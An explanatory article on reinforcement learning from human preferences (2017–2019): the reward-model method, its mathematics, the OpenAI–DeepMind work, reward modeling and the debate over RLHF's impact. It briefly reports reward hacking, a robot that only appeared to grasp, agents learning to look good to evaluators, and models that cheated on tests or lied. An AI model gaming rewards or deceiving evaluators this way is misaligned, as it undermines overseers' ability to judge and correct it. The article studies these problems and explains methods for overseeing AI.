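# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences and its first successors, 2017 to 2019

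## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and two test environments

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a way of training a program to act by asking people to compare examples of its behavior. A person watches two short video clips of the program and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the program trains on the predictions instead of on a goal written in code. The best-known version is from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to play Atari video games and move simulated robots. Over the next two years, researchers combined the method with recorded examples of the task, tried ranking whole attempts instead of comparing clips, and found a way to produce such rankings without asking anyone.

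### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the observation is the picture on the screen (in practice the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving). The action is a joystick movement. The reward follows the score and is +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, −1 when it passes the agent's own, and 0 otherwise.

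A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory, which the papers also call a "segment". The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to people lasted one to two seconds, so a clip of Pong may well show one stroke without either side scoring a point.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that typically takes an observation as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, which is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the Atari games, so a point won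 100 steps later counted for 0.37 of a point won immediately. Their agents took 15 steps per second of play, so 100 steps lasted about seven seconds.

An untrained Pong agent moves its paddle at random and loses most rallies. When it happens to return the ball and win a point, the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded the point slightly more probable. Many of those actions had nothing to do with the point, but they occur just as often before lost points, so over enough rallies their effects cancel and those of the useful actions remain. Agents trained this way need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Nobody tells the agent what a ball is or what the game is about, so anything it learns about the aim comes from the reward.

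### Why a reward can be hard to write down

Pong has a built-in score, but most tasks people might want a robot to do don't. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function of camera pixels and joint angles is high for a properly scrambled egg and low for a burnt one. A programmer can use a rough proxy, such as the number of dark spots visible on the table, but the agent will then optimize for the proxy rather than for a clean table. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt, and that may therefore cover the dirt up.

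Their survey also lists difficulties that have less to do with cheating. A reward often has to guide the agent as well as define the goal. A robot that starts with random movements will probably never receive a reward if it gets one only for the finished egg, so designers add partial rewards along the way, but guiding the agent and defining the goal are hard to balance. Where there are several aims, such as speed and not breaking the crockery, someone has to decide in advance how much of one is worth giving up for another. Outcomes that should never happen are a further problem. In a simulated cancer treatment task, the patient's death would deserve an infinite penalty, but the standard algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so designers choose an arbitrary finite one, even though a small change in the reward can produce very different behavior.

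### Doing, grading and recognizing

If nobody can write down the reward, the agent has to get its goal from people another way. A person can do the task while the agent records it, score the agent's attempts, or say which of two attempts is better.

A demonstration is a recording of a person, or sometimes another trained agent, attempting the task. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the network sees what the demonstrator saw and learns to output what the demonstrator did. It needs neither a reward nor trial and error. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures taken by cameras on a hiker, each labeled with the direction in which the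 hiker walked. The main weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. If a cloned Pong player reaches the ball slightly late, it faces a screen that is missing from the demonstrations because the demonstrator was always on time. With no example to copy, it is likely to err again and drift further from anything it has seen.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrations as evidence about a goal. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behavior is nearly optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Most algorithms repeatedly guess a reward, train a policy on it, compare the policy's behavior with the demonstrations and revise the guess. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which takes a lot of computation, but the agent practices in the environment and so learns to cope with its own mistakes. Another difficulty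 is that many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal.

Agents trained by either approach rarely outperform the person who gave the demonstrations. Behavioral cloning simply copies that person's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning could in principle do better by inferring the goal behind a clumsy attempt, but an algorithm that looks for a reward to justify the demonstrations tends to justify their faults too. If the demonstrator misses every third ball, a reward that fits the record well will not punish missed balls very much. Wirth and colleagues add that all the trajectories come from the expert, so the algorithm gets no evaluation of anything the expert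 did not do. However, Brown and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Syed and Schapire that an agent can outperform its demonstrator if its designers know beforehand which features of a situation raise the true reward and which lower it. This requires the designers to know much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the demonstrations.

A more basic problem is that someone has to be able to do the task. Few people could steer a four-legged robot by setting the force at each of its joints many times a second, but anybody can see whether it is walking. Zhang and colleagues compare the person judging to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help.

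Scoring an agent's behavior requires only this kind of judgment, and the agent could in principle treat the scores as its reward. But someone would then have to watch for the hundreds or thousands of hours that training takes. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. This may be because a six out of ten given in the first hour, when the robot could barely stand, doesn't mean the same as a six given in the third.

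Comparisons are the easiest feedback for a person to give, because the person only has to recognize the better of two attempts. The contractors who judged Pong for Christiano and colleagues first played the game for five minutes. They then read in a guide that it is good to knock the ball past the orange paddle on the left and bad to let it past the green one on the right. Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of trajectories arguably the least demanding type of preference, because the person can see the outcome, whereas someone comparing two single moves has to predict where each will lead. This leaves the algorithm to work out which moments in a clip made the person prefer it. A comparison also carries little information, because it shows which attempt is better but not by how much.

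A reward model, a network trained on human judgments to predict reward (the 2017 term is "reward predictor"), lets an agent learn from a small number of comparisons. People compare clips, and a formula relates their choices to the sum of the model's predicted rewards for each clip. The model then supplies a reward at every step of the agent's training without anyone watching.

Researchers were already training policies from preferences between trajectories before 2017. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) did so for tasks such as balancing a simulated bicycle, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) needed only a couple of dozen rankings to train a policy that drives a simulated car up a hill. The tasks were small, and most methods of the period assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features, usually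 chosen by hand.

### Two environments with a known score

The experiments of 2017 to 2019 mostly used two environments that were already benchmarks in reinforcement learning. One is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012), which is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. At each step, a program receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in the score. The console had 128 bytes of working memory, and a modern computer can run its games at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times their normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues wanted a test that was varied, interesting and free of the experimenter's bias. The console has more than 500 games across many genres, and their developers designed them for human players rather than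 for learning algorithms.

The other environment is MuJoCo (short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move when motors turn their joints and their feet strike the ground. Its standard tasks include Hopper (a one-legged robot), Walker (two legs), HalfCheetah (a flat, two-dimensional runner) and Ant (four legs). In each task, the robot should travel forward as fast as it can, without falling over in the tasks where it can fall. The agent sets a continuous value for the force at every joint rather than choosing an action from a list. It receives compact measurements such as positions and speeds, and its difficulty lies in coordination, whereas in Atari both the agent and its reward model have to make sense of raw images.

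Pong is useful for testing whether an agent can learn from human judgments because the environment already computes a reward. The experimenters hide this true reward from the agent, which learns the aim from comparisons alone, and use it only for grading. They can then measure how well the agent plays and compare it with an agent trained directly on the true reward. For a task like scrambling eggs, which has no computed reward, they would have only people's opinions to grade by.

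To hide the reward from the agent, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen in Atari games. They also stopped telling the agent when a game was over, and let the robot tasks continue after a fall, because ending an episode whenever the robot falls would reveal that falling is bad.

An agent can earn a high true reward without playing well. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk, the best-scoring policy among their learning agents and simple baselines was to do nothing, because an agent that in effect refuses to play loses no points. These tests therefore measure whether a method can recover a given reward from judgments about behavior, not whether that reward expresses what anyone wants.

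When the true reward is known, experimenters can also replace the person with a synthetic oracle, a program that adds up the reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum. If the sums are equal, as often happens in games where points are rare, it reports a tie. The oracle is immediate and free, so researchers can repeat a run several times or try twice as many comparisons. People, however, can misread clips or get tired, and different contractors do not always agree with each other. Results with an oracle are therefore good evidence about the learning algorithm but weak evidence about whether people can supply the feedback it needs.

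The timing of the judgments also matters. Feedback is online when people (or the oracle) judge the agent's current behavior throughout training. Researchers can instead collect all the judgments first and then train the agent on a frozen reward model. Early clips of Pong consist largely of missed balls, so a reward model trained only on those has little basis for judging a better player's long rallies, and its predictions there may be far off. The agent trains to maximize the predicted reward, even where the prediction is too high.

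Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is behavior that raises the predicted reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. Someone who watches only the predicted reward will mistake it for progress. In Atari and MuJoCo, comparing the predicted reward with the hidden true reward reveals the problem, but for a task like cleaning a table, a person would have to look at what the robot is doing.

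## Why safety researchers wanted agents to learn goals from people

The 2017 experiments had both practical and safety purposes. Christiano and colleagues linked the problem of proxy rewards to a wider concern that the objectives of reinforcement learning systems would not match human values. They wrote that enabling people to communicate their actual goals to agents would be a significant step toward addressing this concern.

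### Two papers from June 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that no designer intended. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the designers notice that the robot normally cleans more when it uses more bleach, and reward it for the bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

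Amodei and colleagues thought these failures had common causes and were not just separate design mistakes that a better reward would fix. A robot perceives the office only through imperfect sensors, so its reward has to depend on what it perceives rather than on whether the office is clean. And a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions often stops doing so once an agent optimizes it hard. The researchers expected the problem to grow as agents improved, since finding a dangerous loophole takes a fairly sophisticated agent. They conceded that such failures might not occur in the simple systems of 2016, or that designers could correct them without much harm.

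The discussion of "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes closest to the 2017 experiment. A person could judge a cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt, so designers rely on quick checks such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of steps and training a model to predict the rest. As a toy test, they proposed an Atari agent that cannot see the score and learns from the answers to a handful of questions, such as how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. A year later, Christiano and colleagues ran a very similar experiment, using comparisons instead of point counts. *Concrete Problems* also warns that agents may exploit learned rewards and that freezing a reward model may create further weaknesses.

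In the same month, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) approached the problem through game theory in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Their own example is a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best strategy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. They propose a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the reward and the human a reason to teach it.

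A small example from their paper shows how teaching differs from demonstrating. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51 and the person ignores the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that starts with every θ equally likely and assumes it is watching an expert then infers that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one item of each kind, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items but gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

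Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this, because it assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of the cooperative game in which the person can only state a preference.

### The collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind

The 2017 paper had six authors. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. Amodei and Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems*.

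The two laboratories announced the results a day apart and gave the same reason for the work. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls removing the need for hand-written goals a step toward safe AI, because a simple proxy, or a goal that is slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) adds that a person who keeps judging clips during training can spot and correct unwanted behavior. OpenAI also acknowledged that the agent can do no better than the evaluator's sense of what looks right, and gave the example of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

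Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for this family of methods.) These researchers therefore took little interest in the deeper problems of the approach, such as what happens when people cannot tell whether an outcome is good. Another of his motives was to remove this practical objection so that work on those problems could begin. He considered using only a program to answer the comparisons, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that an experiment with real people would be more convincing.

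### Four requirements

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems and needed little feedback. It also had to work for tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it.

The method had to cover tasks that people can't demonstrate, so the researchers based it on people's judgments of the agent's own behavior. OpenAI showcased it with a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A backflip is easy to judge but hard to specify, and a person has no obvious way to demonstrate one to a machine with a single leg and no arms.

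The researchers wanted to find out whether non-experts could teach, so they hired contractors who knew neither the algorithm nor the environments and described each task to them in one or two sentences. For two of the robot tasks, one of the authors judged the clips instead, for lack of time. The authors also taught the backflip and the other new behaviors. DeepMind's announcement presents the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, but the paper shows non-experts teaching only the benchmark tasks.

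The project differed from earlier work on preferences in its scale. Akrour and colleagues had used small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), for which hand-coded features were enough. Christiano and colleagues used robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games with no hand-coded features, so both the policy and the reward model had to be neural networks.

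The researchers saved feedback by relying on the reward model, so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They also saved time by showing people short clips. Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories, and the 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on feedback would soon matter little. But DeepMind wrote in its announcement that the number of comparisons, from several hundred to several thousand per task, must come down before the method suits real-world problems.

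### The 2018 reward modeling agenda

At DeepMind the experiment grew into a research program. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that behave as a user intends, which they call the agent alignment problem. They divide the problem between a reward model that learns what to achieve and an agent that learns how to achieve it.

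This division lets researchers plug in a more capable agent as reinforcement learning improves. If the agent misbehaves, they can also check whether it has learned the wrong goal or is merely bad at pursuing the right one.

The agenda rests on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that machine learning already handles concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as the difference between a picture of a cat and one of a dog. The other is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems that includes finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding a route can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. The comparison somewhat overstates how easy judging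 is for people, because there is no such pass-or-fail test for a good novel. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that judging a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, though they think judging is again easier if the user also asks for an explanation.

Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modeling* for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided, such as machine code or changes to an ecosystem. An agent, A₁, learns a narrow task from human feedback. It then helps the user judge the work of another agent, A₂, which in turn helps the user judge A₃'s work, and so on. If A₂ writes a fantasy novel, A₁ might summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so that the user can compare drafts without reading each one in full. These jobs are easier than writing the novel, and most educated people could judge whether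 A₁ does them well.

The scheme depends on the quality of the helpers' work. If A₁'s summaries skip the dialogue, nothing stops A₂ from writing terrible dialogue. One remedy in the paper is to have another agent criticize the list of things to check and suggest what is missing. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes at one level grow into larger ones at the next, or whether the training can dampen them.

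Leike and colleagues stress that they offer a research direction, not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh those of different users. They also say that loopholes in the reward model may be the approach's greatest weakness. A surprising action may exploit a loophole, or it may be brilliant, like AlphaGo's move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor. A reward model that penalizes everything unfamiliar would also discourage brilliant actions.

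### The dispute over whether the work helped safety

Researchers later applied the method to language models, and it became a key part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people who worry about AI risk think this commercial success did more harm than the research did good.

Christiano defends the work by arguing that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He adds that the same machinery is needed for more ambitious proposals, such as recursive reward modeling and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He still expects simple versions of the method to run into trouble, and perhaps to prove unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it.

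The main criticism of the work is that it sped up AI development, leaving less time to make it safe. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, that easy public access mattered more, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. He guessed that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Neither had a clean comparison, because the models trained with and without RLHF may have differed in other ways.

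Another commenter argued that Christiano's reply led to a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work made no difference to safety, and if they wouldn't have, the work is responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters by making things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This is a fair answer, but the early work could have given safety researchers a head start only if it also gave one to everyone else. Whether it was worthwhile then depends on how much each group gained, and the participants had only rough guesses about that.

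Another criticism is that people reward what looks good to them, so an agent may learn to look good, which makes its remaining faults harder to notice. Christiano accepts that some bad behavior looks fine. He replies that researchers can still train systems without RLHF, or let a weak evaluator train a system and a stronger one check the results, which gives them realistic examples of deceived evaluators to study. He also thinks that developers without RLHF would hide the same faults with cruder fixes. This answers the charge that the research made such faults harder to study, but a company that relies on its evaluators' approval may still release a system with faults the evaluators missed. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* therefore argues that developers should disclose more about how they use the method and what they do to reduce its risks, so that outsiders can hold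 them to account.

In an undated post on X, Leike wrote that applying RLHF to language models had made alignment work much more practical. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the problem as increasingly solvable, but notes that some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning cheated on tests or lied. The same essay, as quoted in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, also cautions that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because their models "aren't really superhuman yet". The 2018 agenda was meant for the harder case, in which people can no longer judge an agent's work without help from another agent.

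## The 2017 method: from a choice between two clips to a trained agent

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together because each depends on the other. Neither network is useful at the start. The reward model learns from a person's choices between clips of the agent, and the agent needs the predicted rewards to improve.

### Three processes at once

In the first process, the agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy on the predicted rewards.

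In the second process, a program cuts clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. Clips last 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) in the robot tasks. The researchers told contractors to select the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they had seen. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". An answer took three to five seconds on average.

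The third process refits the reward model to the accumulated comparisons.

The three processes run at the same time. While a contractor decides between two clips, the agent keeps training with the latest version of the reward model. In Pong, the first comparisons might train the reward model to score hitting the ball above missing it. The agent then learns to return more balls, so its new clips show longer rallies, which contractors can then compare.

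The reward model outputs one number per step. For the robots, it is a small network with two layers of 64 units that takes the current observation and action as input. For Atari, it is a convolutional network, the usual type for images, that takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It has no memory beyond those frames, so it cannot learn a reward that depends on earlier events in the game. Christiano and colleagues suggest a network with memory for such cases.

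### From two sums to a probability

To predict a person's choice, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the probability that one beats the other.

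Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2. The difference is 1, so the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 0.731. It would be 0.5 if the sums were equal and 0.953 if the difference were 3. The sums leave out the discount factor, so reward at the end of a clip counts as much as reward at the beginning.

The reward model learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose:

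loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer: 1 and 0 if they chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if they chose clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two clips' predicted rewards add up to the same total. The model therefore learns from ties, but not from "can't tell" answers, which the researchers leave out of the database.

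People also press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. A random answer favors clip 1 half the time, so the probability of choosing clip 1 becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The loss is −log 0.708 = 0.345 (using natural logarithms) if the person chooses clip 1, and −log 0.292 = 1.23 if they choose clip 2. Training then changes the network's weights to raise the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lower those in the other.

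The error term matters most when the model gives one clip a high probability of being chosen and the person picks the other. Suppose clip 1's sum is 10 higher and the person picks clip 2. Without the error term, the model gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005, and the loss is about 10. With it, the probability cannot fall below 0.05, and the loss is about 3. The effect on training is larger than this drop in loss, because training depends on how fast the loss changes as the gap between the sums changes. At a gap of 10, the error term makes that rate more than a thousand times smaller, so the answer has little effect on the model's predictions, as if it were a slip.

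### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons cannot determine the average reward. If the reward model adds 3 to its prediction at every step, the sum for any 25-step clip rises by 75. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so the difference between their sums stays the same, and so does every predicted probability.

Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 0.05 for Atari and 1 for the robots. Doubling every reward would make the predicted probabilities more extreme without changing which clips or policies rank higher, but it would affect the learning algorithm, whose settings suit rewards of a certain size. Fixing the scale let the researchers keep the settings that already worked with the real reward.

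Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If a constant of 2 turns the −1 into +1, the best policy is never to arrive. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both reward functions equally well. Christiano and colleagues had removed the endings of episodes to avoid giving away the goal, and this also protected them from this problem. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains why other researchers commonly fix the length of their tasks.

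The rewards within a clip are also uncertain. If a clip of Pong shows one good return, the model could assign a reward of 1 to the moment of contact or 0.04 to each of the clip's 25 steps. Both add up to 1, so a comparison with another clip fits both equally well. Other clips that cut the rally at different points will narrow the possibilities. But as *PAWS* (2026) points out, most methods of this kind fit their model to whole clips and then use its predictions for single steps, where the comparisons constrain it less. *PAWS* instead keeps scoring whole clips while training the policy.

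### Three reward models and a choice of questions

Many different neural networks can fit the same few hundred comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three reward models. They normalize each model's output separately, then average the results to get the agent's reward.

Each model learns from its own random sample of the database. The sample is as large as the database but drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. In a large database, this leaves out about 1/e of the comparisons, or 37%. Christiano and colleagues hold out the same fraction as a validation set for each model, to check how well it predicts answers it has not trained on.

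The researchers use the validation loss to control overfitting, which occurs when a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new ones. A penalty on large weights makes memorizing harder, and they adjust it to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. When the validation loss is above this range, the model is probably memorizing and needs a stronger penalty. They can weaken the penalty when the loss is below the range, so that the model fits the answers more closely. For Atari, they also use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

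The ensemble has a second use, which is to decide what to ask people. The program samples ten times as many pairs of clips as it will show, drawing them from the agent's latest behavior. Each of the three models predicts which clip the person will choose, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. These might be three of the candidates, with each model's probability that the person prefers the first clip:

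| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The program would choose pair A because, whatever the person answers, at least one model will have been badly wrong and will have to change. The models already agree on pair B, so the answer will probably teach them little. On pair C, every model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, perhaps because the clips are equally good. The models are uncertain but don't disagree, so the variance is zero.

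If all three networks make the same mistake, however, they don't disagree, so the program may not select the pairs that would reveal it. Disagreement also doesn't show whether an answer would improve the agent's behavior. Christiano and colleagues call the procedure a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information. In some of their tests, the procedure did worse than choosing pairs at random.

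### Keeping up with a changing agent

The reward model has to be fairly good early on, or the agent will start by learning the wrong thing. It also needs new comparisons later, when the agent reaches situations that the early clips did not show. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask people for many comparisons at first and fewer as training goes on.

For the robots, "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" collected a quarter of all comparisons from an untrained policy that moved at random. The rate of questions after T time steps was then proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it halved after two million steps and fell to a quarter after six million. For Atari, the paper started with 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, which made the agent less likely to settle into a bad policy that it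 could not later unlearn. The Atari formula used five million in place of two million, so the rate fell to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million frames. With real people, the schedule was approximate because contractors worked at uneven rates.

The Atari reward model also trains repeatedly on only the 3,000 most recent comparisons. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, the oldest 2,500 have dropped out by the end. Keeping them all would have made the newest answers, which are about the agent's current play, only a small part of the training data. The drawback is that training no longer reinforces what the model learned from the earliest clips.

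The reward model keeps learning while the agent trains, so the same action may earn a different reward later. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Other researchers had already used these methods successfully with changing rewards. The methods learn mainly from behavior that the current policy has just produced, so old predicted rewards soon drop out of training.

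For Atari, the researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a critic to estimate how much reward will follow from the present situation. An action becomes more probable if it brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it brings less. The 2018 Atari experiments used a different algorithm, DQN. For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. TRPO normally relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring long enough, but when the reward changes during training, the agent may stop exploring too soon. The researchers therefore adjusted a bonus for unpredictable actions, the only setting they changed from its usual value in either algorithm.

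### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts choices between clips from their summed rewards, which only works if people choose by something like summed reward. For example, two clips of Pong in which nobody scores both have a true reward of 0, so they are tied by summed reward. But if the agent's paddle is in line with the approaching ball in the first clip and at the wrong end of the screen in the second, most people would probably choose the first, because they can see what is about to happen.

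Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Let V(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation s. In an environment without chance events, a clip's regret is V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)). If an agent loses 1 point per step and takes two steps toward the goal, the clip's summed reward is −2 and its regret is 0. If it takes two steps away from the goal, the summed reward is still −2, but the regret is 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the negative of the regret replaces the summed reward.

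To find out which quantity better predicts people's choices, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move costs money. After playing the game, they compared pairs of short clips. The final dataset had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the game.

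Because the researchers had taught the participants the rewards, they could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every clip. They measured each formula's average loss on comparisons that had not been used to set its scale. Summed reward had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's answers a probability of roughly 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret, so regret was better, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Summed reward also cannot explain why, among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to where it began.

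Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from the comparisons and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always led to nearly optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of clips to help the summed-reward formula. Without those clips, it did worse than a random policy. However, summed reward has its problem with constants when episodes vary in length, as the van's trips do. The 2017 tasks did not vary in length, so these results may overstate how much the formula hurt the results of Christiano and colleagues.

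*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch from a robotics study with five volunteers. The screen showed each clip's summed reward for the volunteers to consult in difficult cases. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of them chose the clip with the lower sum even though they could see both sums, because a clip can score well but look clumsy or indirect. With so few volunteers and a selected example, this is weak evidence.

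A weakness of regret is that it assumes the person judging knows the best possible play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wrongly believes that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to a treasure. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A regret-based method that uses the real grid, and treats the person's choices as if they were based on it too, will infer that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding the person's own estimate of future reward to the clip's summed reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers what the person wants even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong. It also works if people judge by summed reward alone. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another compromise, in which the person only has to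 understand how the agent in the clips is likely to continue, not how a perfect agent would.

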